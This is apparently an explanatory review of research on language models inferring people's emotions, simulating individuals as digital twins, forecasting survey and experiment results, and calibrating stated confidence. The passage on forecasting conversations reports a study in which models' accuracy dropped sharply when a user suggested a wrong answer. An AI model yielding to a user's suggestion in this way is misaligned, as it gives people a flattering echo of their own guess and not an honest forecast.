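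| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People less similar to the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Each figure is an average over the labels, so the F1 scores don't follow exactly from the precision and recall beside them.

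The models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors had ticked. They also tended to tick more labels than the authors did, but their precision was no lower than people's, so they were not just guessing indiscriminately. Even so, they missed half of what the authors reported, and most of the labels they chose were wrong. Merging the 28 labels into seven broad ones improved everyone's results but left many errors, so confusion between near-synonyms such as joy and excitement was only part of the problem.

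Li and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an author and a reader each tick "pride" for 10% of posts. If they ticked at random, they would still agree on 82% of posts, mostly because neither had ticked it. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The models' median kappa across the labels was 0.32, compared with 0.28 for people similar to the author and about 0.24 for the others. No emotion scored above about 0.45. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for customer-service chats with the participants' own and also found low agreement, averaging 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

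Readers did best when the author had used an explicit word such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on a post that simply introduced a pet dove called Toki, where the owner had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. The models also seem to have labelled almost every post with an emotion, even when the author reported none. Authors called 6.3% of posts neutral (about 46), but the models' majority vote called only 0.1% neutral (about one).

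Readers similar to the author had a small but statistically reliable advantage. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made even less difference, and the median F1 for a post stayed at 0.40. A chatbot would therefore gain little from learning these details about a friend who stays silent.

#### Five models that agree

The five models all agreed on 84% of decisions about whether a label applied, while people all agreed on 70%. Both figures are high partly because most of these decisions are easy, since few posts express grief or remorse. But the models also agreed with one another more than people did when agreement was measured by how closely each rater's answers tracked the other raters' average.

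How much agreement among the five models adds to the evidence for a reading depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each model is right 60% of the time on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer will be right 88% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it will be right 60% of the time, the same as a single model's answer. These five came from only three companies and probably learned from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. When a user pastes the same story about a friend into three chatbots and gets the same explanation each time, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

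The people who wrote the posts in this study labelled what their posts *expressed*. A miserable person who posted a cheerful holiday photograph could correctly tick "joy", and a reader who agreed would be scored as correct without knowing about the misery. Li and colleagues describe their results as a failure to capture posters' private states, but they tested an easier task. Someone trying to infer what the poster felt would probably do worse.

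### From an event to a feeling

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) did ask people what they had felt and why. It used appraisal theory, which also supplied the answer to the question about Alfonso and his supervisor. According to the theory, two people who lose the same job may feel very differently if one blames herself and the other had hoped to leave.

The researchers collected accounts of recent emotional events from 1,000 people in the UK and the US. A chatbot asked each person a few questions and assembled the answers into a short story, which the person could correct. One narrator had bet on Michigan's basketball team and watched it lose a big game. The narrators then described how they had appraised the event on five dimensions:

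- relevance, or how much the event mattered to them
- certainty, or whether things went as they expected
- congruence, or whether the event helped or hurt them
- control, or whether they felt able to influence it
- accountability, or who or what was responsible

When asked about control, the Michigan fan said they had none because they were only watching from home. Each narrator then rated 22 more detailed statements, such as "This situation is fair and deserved". Finally, they reported how positive and how negative they had felt, and chose from 20 groups of emotions.

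For 500 of the stories, five observers read the text and answered the same questions as if they were the narrator. Six models did the same for the whole chain. The strongest were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other four were much smaller open models. The "error" measure in the table gives extra weight to large mistakes, and lower values are better.

| Compared with the narrator's own answers | Observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
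|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error in strength of negative feeling | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Error in strength of positive feeling | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Negative emotions, F1 averaged over labels | 0.449 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Positive emotions, F1 averaged over labels | 0.470 | 0.499 | 0.475 |
| Positive emotions, F1 averaged over stories | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |

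Both models beat the typical observer on every measure except the last. But a model can beat an observer on ratings with little insight into the particular narrator, because a rater can reduce large errors by avoiding extreme answers. In the data of Bagdon and colleagues, giving every event the average rating was more accurate than a single reader and about as accurate as averaging three readers' ratings.

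Sun and colleagues conclude that models have trouble recognizing positive emotions, but this depends on how the scores are averaged. Claude and GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than the observers when averaged over labels, but clearly lower when averaged over stories. Some gaps are large however the score is calculated. For example, GPT-5.2 found hope in only 32% of the stories whose narrators reported it, while observers found it in 60%.

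Disgust was the hardest negative emotion for the models. GPT-5.2 found it in about 11% of the stories in which narrators reported it, while observers found it in 32%. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) offer a possible reason in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*. They broke down the internal activity of seven small open models into separate features, then switched features off to see which ones affected the answer. The features for disgust were weak, and those for anger often overshadowed them. Nobody has checked whether the same is true of GPT-5.2 or Claude.

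#### Reasons as well as labels

A model could choose the right emotion for the wrong reason, so Sun and colleagues also compared the written explanations. Two people judged 57% of Claude's and GPT-5.2's explanations to be consistent with the narrator's own, compared with 45% of the observers'. When they had to choose the best explanation, they picked an observer's 15.2% of the time, Claude's 14.9% and GPT-5.2's 12.1%.

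The researchers interpret this as a shortfall in the models' reasoning, but the evidence is weak for the two strongest models. The gap between Claude and the observers is tiny, and the two judges chose the same best answer only 22% of the time.

In one case, Claude came closer than the human observer to what the narrator reported. The 96-year-old mother of the narrator's friend had died after a long illness. The narrator felt "OK" and said the death had neither really helped nor hurt them. The observer answered that it had hurt, because someone the narrator knew had died, while Claude answered that it had not really hurt. In another case, Claude exaggerated by describing the Michigan fan as "completely powerless", when the fan had made only the obvious point about watching from home.

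This tendency to exaggerate affects the models' predictions. When the researchers gave the models the narrators' own explanations, predictions of the appraisal ratings improved. When they gave the models explanations that the models had written, most predictions got worse. GPT-5.2's F1 for negative emotions, averaged over stories, fell by 0.10, and its error in judging the strength of negative feeling rose. A chatbot that reasons at length about why a friend must be hurt may likewise conclude that the friend is more hurt than the facts support.

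The test was easier in one important way than many real requests, such as a question about a silent friend's feelings. The chatbot that collected the stories had asked each narrator how the situation left them feeling, so many of the stories include the answer. The Michigan fan's story, for example, includes the words "upset and frustrated".

#### Knowing where people would disagree

The five observers often gave different answers about the same story. Predicting where observers disagree would help a model identify stories that are open to more than one reading. Sun and colleagues tested whether models could do this, but only with the four smaller ones. They ran each model repeatedly on the same story and compared the spread of its ratings with that of the observers' ratings.

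The models reproduced the pattern of disagreement barely better than chance. The test in effect asked them which of the 22 statements the observers would disagree about most. They were right for 3.4% to 5.4% of stories, and a random choice would be right for 4.5%. Giving a model each observer's age, personality and other details made no consistent difference, and adding the observers' written reasoning raised the best result to only 8.6%. Five observers are too few to measure disagreement precisely, so even a very good model would have scored well below 100%. Still, these models' answers did not vary on the same statements as people's answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude may do better, but the study has no results for them on this question.

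### What a voice adds

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether audio of a speaker's voice helps a model predict what the speaker feels. They trained models on listeners' ratings of podcast clips and checked the models' predictions against how other speakers rated their own feelings. The ratings covered valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited).

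The predictions were scored with a concordance coefficient, where 1 means two sets of ratings are identical and 0 means they don't agree at all. On a set of unscripted monologues, the audio model's predictions of activation (level of excitement) scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own. The model had learned to detect how excited people sound, which in these recordings was almost unrelated to how excited they said they were. The listeners did no better than the model at matching the speakers' ratings, with agreement at or below zero.

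Valence was easier to infer. Most models reached about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings, and the best came close to the listeners' 0.35. Models that read a transcript generally did better than the one that heard the audio, which fits the older finding that people reveal their thoughts mainly through words.

The models did much better when the speaker was talking about something personally important. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B reached 0.8 on valence for monologues with the highest importance score, but results were close to zero for those with low scores. This suggests that a model can more easily judge whether someone feels good or bad about a divorce than about a film plot.

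There are two reasons for caution. First, gpt-oss-20B itself assigned the importance scores, and it may have given high scores to monologues in which the feeling was easy to read, although the researchers reviewed a tenth of the scores for obvious errors. Second, important events may be either very good or very bad, which would spread out the true ratings. A concordance coefficient tends to be higher when the true ratings are more spread out, even if the typical error is the same size.

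### When the model's word sounds better

For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected almost 34,000 Reddit posts in which writers named their own emotion after a phrase such as "I feel" or "I am". They hid the emotion word and had models fill it in.

GPT-4o did best, choosing the writer's exact word 36% of the time when given four similar solved examples. The researchers also broke each word down into basic emotions and positive or negative sentiment, so that "furious" could match "angry". By this measure, GPT-4o was right 44% of the time. Giving it about 1,000 more words of a post did not improve its accuracy. Models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", while the writers more often used plain ones such as "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired".

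Three experts on emotion then read 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word still differed from the writer's after this breakdown. They chose the word that fitted each post better, without knowing which word was the writer's. A majority chose GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and judged the two equally good for five. There was no majority for the other 22.

The difference between 97 and 89 is small enough to be chance. The experts also agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.21), and one of the three preferred the writers' words overall. But even a tie is striking, because GPT-4o had misread every one of these posts according to the writers themselves. If the experts' verdicts had been the answer key, the model would have scored slightly higher than the writers at describing the writers' own feelings.

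The experts' reasons help explain this. When they chose the writer's word, they most often said it matched other details in the post. When they chose the model's, they were more likely than usual to say it was more specific or better fitted the definition of an emotion. They were judging which word best suited the text, and a language model is built to find words that suit a text.

A plausible reading would be true of many people in the same situation. Most people are sad when a friend's mother dies, so "sad" is plausible, but it poorly described the narrator who felt "OK". The reading that sounds best may therefore be wrong when a person differs from the usual case. People who rate chatbot replies during training are in much the same position as these experts.

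### What if the person is wrong?

People sometimes misreport their own feelings, so some answers counted as model errors may be correct. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of the labels writers gave their own posts could not reasonably fit the text, but kept them because no outsider could verify what the writer felt. Bagdon and colleagues warn that the writers in their study may have misremembered old events or chosen more respectable answers.

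The timing of a report can also change how accurate observers appear. In El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues, speakers rated themselves straight after speaking, and their agreement with listeners on valence was about 0.3. In another set of recordings, speakers rated themselves after watching the recording, and the agreement was 0.78. The second set was acted, which may explain part of the difference. But people who watch themselves also see and hear what an observer does, and may start to judge themselves from the outside. If so, a later report can make observers look more accurate without being closer to the original feeling. Ickes's tests of empathic accuracy may have the same problem, because people in them also watch themselves before they report.

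Unreliable reports also limit the score that any model can reach. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) describes models that used people's written accounts to estimate their answers to a depression questionnaire. For individual questions, the estimates correlated with the actual answers at 0.56 to 0.78. When people answer such questions twice, two weeks apart, their two answers correlate at only 0.55 to 0.73. In theory, even a perfect measure of someone's state can't correlate with a questionnaire at more than the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, here roughly 0.74 to 0.85. Some of the models' results were near this limit, though the true limit may be higher because symptoms can change in two weeks.

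But random errors in the reports don't explain why the same models systematically inferred symptoms in people who reported none and underestimated severe symptoms. They also don't explain why GPT-5.2 missed hope so much more often than human observers did, since both were judged against the same reports.

A second source of evidence can sometimes show who was wrong. In the case of the dead mother, the author's account of the event clearly shows that the two readers who chose joy had misunderstood what the post was about. Repeated reports would also help, because a tester could give more weight to feelings that a person describes the same way immediately and a week later.

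The tone of a person's words is a limited check on a model's reading of their mood. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a trial of a chatbot for mindfulness training, the language of people who used the specialised chatbot became more positive than that of people who used a general one, but the two groups' ratings of their own mood did not differ reliably. *GenAI-DBT* concludes that the tone of a text can add to a self-report but can't replace it. If a tester treated tone as the truth, a model that judged only tone would look accurate even if it misread how the person felt.

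A tester could ask the silent friend on Thursday why she hadn't replied, ask again a month later, and look at her calendar for that week. If she says both times that she was busy and the calendar is full, a model's inference that she was hurt is very probably wrong. If the calendar is empty, the tester has a reason to doubt her but no evidence that she was hurt, and should not count either explanation as correct.

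## Forecasting how people will respond

Language models have become good at forecasting how a large group will respond on average, but they are still poor at forecasting what one person will say, even with hundreds of facts about that person. A user who wants to apologise to a friend who has gone silent needs a forecast of how that one friend will take it.

### Averages, spread and individuals

A forecast can describe a group accurately but be no help in predicting how any one member will respond. Suppose a manager plans to hold the weekly meeting at 8 a.m. and asks ten colleagues to rate the plan from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent). Five rate it 2 and five rate it 6. The table compares their answers with two forecasts.

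| | Average | Standard deviation | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 4 | 2 | |
| Forecast of 4 for everyone | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Forecast of 2 for five people and 6 for five, picked at random | 4 | 2 | about 2 |

Both forecasts get the average exactly right, and the random one also gets the spread right. But both miss by about two points per person, a third of the scale. From the random forecast, the manager would correctly learn that the plan divides the office, but not who objects.

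### The results of experiments

In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random half of the participants, then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could forecast such effects. They had it simulate how representative samples of Americans would answer with and without the message, and subtracted one average from the other. Across 476 effects from 70 experiments, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasts.

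GPT-4 might have read about these experiments in training, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. If the model had only been remembering results, its accuracy should have dropped on these studies, but its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.90. GPT-4 had probably read about similar experiments, but so have human experts, and drawing on such experiments is a legitimate way to forecast.

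The later journal version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), also found high correlations but reported that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Its forecasts were around twice the real size, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. The correlation doesn't show this, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. GPT-4 was therefore much better at predicting which message would work best than whether any of them would make much difference.

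*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models more strictly, using only results that first became public in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The models read the researchers' plans, without web access, and forecast the size of each effect. For example, they forecast how much a pricing experiment would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something.

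OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Most effects in such experiments are small, so a small error is not impressive by itself, but always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Astra's average squared error was about 40% lower than that method's, and nearly half that of always predicting no effect.

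Astra also exaggerated less than GPT-4. The line of best fit between its forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean the forecasts were on the right scale. Forecasts twice as large as the real effects would give a slope of about 0.5. The two projects used different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

Each model also gave a range that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five models contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, but those from GPT-5.1, which has the earliest training cutoff, contained it only 65% of the time. Predictions with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard an effect was to predict.

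A result can leak before its official release, for instance through a conference talk. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and prompted the models for any results they had memorised. The models produced none from the papers she kept but some from papers she had excluded. Their forecasts also beat the simple average after she removed the papers that each model had forecast best, where a leak would be most likely to show. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the models' success. However, the experiments may have been unusually predictable, because Vivalt needed detailed plans and results that she could match to them. The main analysis included only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions she extracted.

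We can learn little about any one person from even an exact forecast of a treatment effect. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy by 0.1 standard deviations, and opinions follow a bell curve with the same spread among people who saw the message and people who didn't. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one who saw the message will be more supportive only 53% of the time.

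### Simulating one person

To forecast an individual's answers, researchers give a model a lot of information about that person and ask it to answer as they would. They often call the result a digital twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024) built such simulations from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and compared their answers with the real participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion.

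The simulations scored 85%, a figure that is easy to misread. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later, and the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by the participant's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation matched / share of answers the person repeated

Suppose Maria repeats 80% of her answers, and her simulation matches 68% of them. The normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means a simulation matches a person as well as the person matches herself. That is a sensible standard, but a score of 85% doesn't mean that a forecast about Maria has an 85% chance of being right, because the simulation was wrong about nearly a third of her answers.

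The difference is clearer in scores on single questions. In one set of results using GPT-4o, the simulations matched 70% of answers about public spending on health, or 91% after normalisation. For spending on space exploration, they matched 33%, or 45% after normalisation. The question offers three main answers (too much, too little or about right), so random guessing would also have matched about 33%.

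Demographic facts alone can account for much of the 85%. Simulations given only those facts reached about 70% after normalisation, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calculates that the interview added about 15 points. That is a real improvement, but Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the data are not public. So outsiders can't check how closely the interviews had already covered the test questions.

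Peng and colleagues ran a larger test on people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions on topics including personality and economic preferences. Digital twins built from this dataset had earlier scored 72%, or 88% after normalisation, but that test did not compare them with a demographic forecast. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each person's twin.

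The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
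| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Those facts and all other answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, which could easily be chance. The answers did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

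Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across all the questions that one person answered. A simulation can do well on that measure without any information about the person, because almost everyone agrees more with some statements than with others. The correlation across people is more relevant to a user who wants to know how his friend differs from other people.

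The two projects also differed in how closely the information matched the questions. An interview about someone's life is probably more useful for predicting her views on social issues than a personality test is for predicting whether she would share a certain article. Eyal and colleagues found something similar in couples. Asking a partner questions helped only with the statements they had discussed.

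Newer models did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation in any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from text they had written. In many cases, the estimates stayed close to the average score, which could still keep the average error low because most people score near the average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. The leading models of late 2026 may be better at this, as they are at forecasting experiments.

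### Why simulated people are too alike

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues explain this by saying that the model starts from its usual answer and adjusts it too little for information about a person. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from the real person's answer, 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no information about the person, and 0.132 from the answer it gave with only demographic facts.

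Variation also disappears if a simulation always gives the most likely answer. For example, if 60% of nurses would accept an extra shift, all 100 nurses in such a simulation would accept it.

Another cause is that the twins made too few human mistakes. They tended to get every question with a correct answer right, while different people got different questions wrong. The twins reproduced the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. They probably learned the classic result from published research, so tests on famous experiments can make simulations look better than they are.

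A narrow spread can be appropriate, because a forecaster who knows little about each person should make similar forecasts for all of them. If the forecasts correlate with the real answers at 0.2, the squared error is smallest when the forecasts vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. The mistake is to treat these best guesses as the full range of likely responses. If 95 of 100 simulated colleagues approve of the 8 a.m. meeting, the manager may conclude that any one colleague is 95% likely to approve. If only 70 of 100 real colleagues would approve, she is overconfident by 25 points, even though the model never stated a probability.

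A model can describe the spread of a group's answers better when it forecasts the distribution directly. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how groups of Europeans would answer surveys after seeing a few examples. On new questions, about 3% of the forecast answers would have had to move to other options to match the real distribution. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction in which groups differed 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model that used demographics. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), additional training on 2.9 million answers from earlier experiments made a model's forecasts match the distribution of answers in unfamiliar studies 36% better.

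A model can simulate people's answers realistically and still fail to predict what would change them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found only a weak link between how closely simulated answers resembled real ones and how accurately they predicted treatment effects. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predictions less accurate. The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because models inferred what people would do from what they would say.

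Even a perfectly accurate distribution of views would not identify who holds each one, as the random forecast for the 8 a.m. meeting shows. It is also unclear whether models can identify which questions divide people, since the smaller models that Sun and colleagues tested barely did.

### Reading where a conversation is going

A user can often give a model the conversation itself, not just a demographic profile. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, tested how well eight models could infer from conversations how certain the speakers were. In one collection, strangers talked by video and then privately rated how much they liked each other. In another, people bargained over camping supplies and rated their satisfaction with the deal. The third contained conversations about hotel and restaurant bookings, which outside readers rated for satisfaction. The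 researchers converted the ratings into probabilities, such as how certain one stranger was of liking the other, and asked the models to predict them.

Their main measure was the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model's forecasts) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A score of 0 means a model does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means it does worse. The models' direct forecasts averaged −370%, so their squared error was nearly five times that of always predicting the average. After the researchers rescaled the forecasts using a small sample of real ratings, the models explained 1.5% of the variance on average and about 7% at best. Using eight times as many ratings raised the best result to 12.5%, but the average was still only 2.1%.

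Explaining 7% of the variance reduces the typical error by less than 4%. An ordinary chatbot user would also get the direct forecast, without the rescaling that made it useful. The test may understate what the models understood, because converting ratings into probabilities adds noise and polite strangers may not reveal how much they like each other. The researchers say the task is difficult for people too.

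The user can also bias a forecast by offering his own. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) tested four open models on forecasting the outcomes of unfinished conversations, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal. Accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points when the user suggested a wrong answer and rose by 18 to 42 points when he suggested the right one. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but a user who wants an independent forecast would do better to ask for it before saying, for example, that he expects his friend to be furious.

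#### From a state of mind to the next reply

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on real conversations involving counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, the models read part of a conversation and chose the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, emotion or other mental state. Most models were right more than 80% of the time. In the second task, the models saw only a profile of the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, not the conversation itself, and had to choose which of four continuations had actually followed.

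GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on the first task but only 15% to 17% on the second, where random guessing would score 25%. Most other models also scored near or below chance on the second task. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with 80% to 87%.

Scores below chance suggest that the wrong options were misleading. GPT-4o wrote them to resemble the real continuation, and verifiers checked them. When the researchers took the wrong options from unrelated conversations instead, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%, depending on the kind of conversation. It may have succeeded on this easier version largely by matching topics.

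The second task is solvable, at least for experts. A professional counsellor answered all 20 sampled questions correctly, while an expert in coding dialogue and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16. But the researchers had kept only about half of the original questions, partly to remove ones the verifiers disagreed on. That makes the test easier than forecasting a real conversation, where no one can set aside the ambiguous cases. The task is also harder than a user's request in one respect, because it leaves out the conversation. The models improved steadily as the researchers restored more of it.

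The researchers also tested whether Gemini was using the profiles. They replaced each profile with a contradictory one and made "none of the above" the correct answer. Gemini got 80% to 95% right, which they take as evidence that it had not memorised the answers. However, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 97% to 99% on this check, despite getting less than 8% on the original task. A model can apparently pass the check by tending to reject every option.

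Better evidence comes from giving that Mistral model Gemini's written reasoning, which raised the model's score on counselling conversations from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. Gemini's reasoning evidently contained something useful, but it also explained which continuations to reject, so the score may have risen partly because the model was given most of the answer.

### What a survey says about a colleague

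A good forecast for a group provides a base rate for an individual. Suppose a model forecasts that a work message on a Sunday would annoy 70% of office workers, and a user asks whether one would annoy a colleague he barely knows. If the forecast is accurate and nothing suggests that she is unusual, 70% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that she will be annoyed. The model's success with surveys does not justify telling the user that she *will* be annoyed, or raising the figure to 95% because annoyance is the most likely response.

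Even the 70% depends on whether survey answers carry over to the user's situation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that researchers often check simulated participants in one setting and then trust them in a related one, and that there is little agreement on what makes such simulations valid. A partner's reaction to an apology differs from a survey answer because it depends on earlier quarrels and the exact words, and it has consequences for both people. The digital twins also did worse when people had a reason to give a respectable answer, as many probably do when a researcher asks how they treat a partner.

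These studies didn't give the models what a partner knows, so they don't show that forecasting a partner's response is hopeless. A user may remember how their partner reacted to the same thing last month, which is probably more useful than hundreds of answers about the partner's personality. Suppose the colleague replied cheerfully to a Sunday message a few weeks ago. If 80% of people who don't mind such messages would reply cheerfully, but only 20% of those who do mind would, then by Bayes' rule her reply lowers the probability that she minds from 70% to 37%. A chatbot that asks how she responded last time could reverse its forecast.

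## Whether a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

If a chatbot tells a user there is a 37% chance that his colleague minds Sunday messages, how far he can trust that figure depends on how well the model is calibrated. The little evidence on calibration for questions about emotions and beliefs suggests that models are usually too confident, and that their confidence tracks their accuracy well on some tests and poorly on others. Most research on confidence uses factual questions because the answers are easier to check.

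### Three ways to get a figure

Suppose a user asks whether his silent friend is hurt, and the model answers yes. A researcher can measure the model's confidence in at least three ways. She can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, and it may answer 80%. If she has access to the model's probabilities, she can compare those for "yes" and "no". She can also ask the original question 20 times with some randomness in the output. If the model answers "yes" 16 times, its confidence by this method is 80%.

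These figures measure different things. A stated percentage is text the model generates, like the rest of its answer, and it shows some human habits, such as rounding. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the percentages ordinary chat models gave on one test were multiples of five. The probability of "yes" measures how likely the model is to produce that word after this particular account, so rewording the account can change it. Repeated sampling measures consistency, so a model that misreads the friend in the same way every time will appear 100% confident.

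A probability can also reflect how much people in general disagree. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave ten small models about 3,000 survey questions. The models spread their probabilities more widely on questions that divided the real respondents, with correlations above 0.5 for the best measures. But the answer they rated most likely matched the public's most common answer only 27% to 43% of the time, and chance was about 27%. A 60% probability for "hurt" may therefore partly reflect how divided people would be about such a silence. None of the three methods adds any information about this friend.

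### Scoring confidence

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = [(c₁ − o₁)² + (c₂ − o₂)² + … + (cₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here c is the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer gives a score of 0.25.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy in groups. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps:

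ECE = (n₁/n) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + (n₂/n) × |accuracy₂ − confidence₂| + …

Each term covers one bin, and n₁ is the number of answers in the first.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about what people feel. It states 90% confidence in five answers and 60% in the other five, and gets three right in each group. Its accuracy is 60% and its mean confidence is 75%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.15. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.285. It would have been 0.24 if the model had stated 60% confidence every time.

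A model that always states its average accuracy has a calibration error of zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, often with AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

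The table adds a third model, which also gets six of ten answers right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (three right), 60% on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Only the third model's confidence would help a user decide which answers to doubt. The Brier score rewards such confidence because it penalises both poor calibration and poor separation (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026).

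### Confidence about emotions and beliefs

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) directly tested calibration on emotion. Models rated the emotion evoked by short texts from 0 to 100 on pleasantness, excitement and sense of control. They also gave the probability that each rating was within a set distance of the human annotators' rating. The project also covered politeness and other qualities of a text. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

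| Quality rated | Rank correlation with people's ratings | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Excitement | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Control | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Politeness | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

All four Brier scores are worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Even on pleasantness, where the model ranked the texts much as people did, it misjudged how close its ratings were to theirs. Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but errors this large probably mean overconfidence, because underconfidence would require very low stated confidence, which models seldom give. The same model's calibration error was only 0.08 when it rated how offensive a text was, so its confidence is more reliable on some judgments than others.

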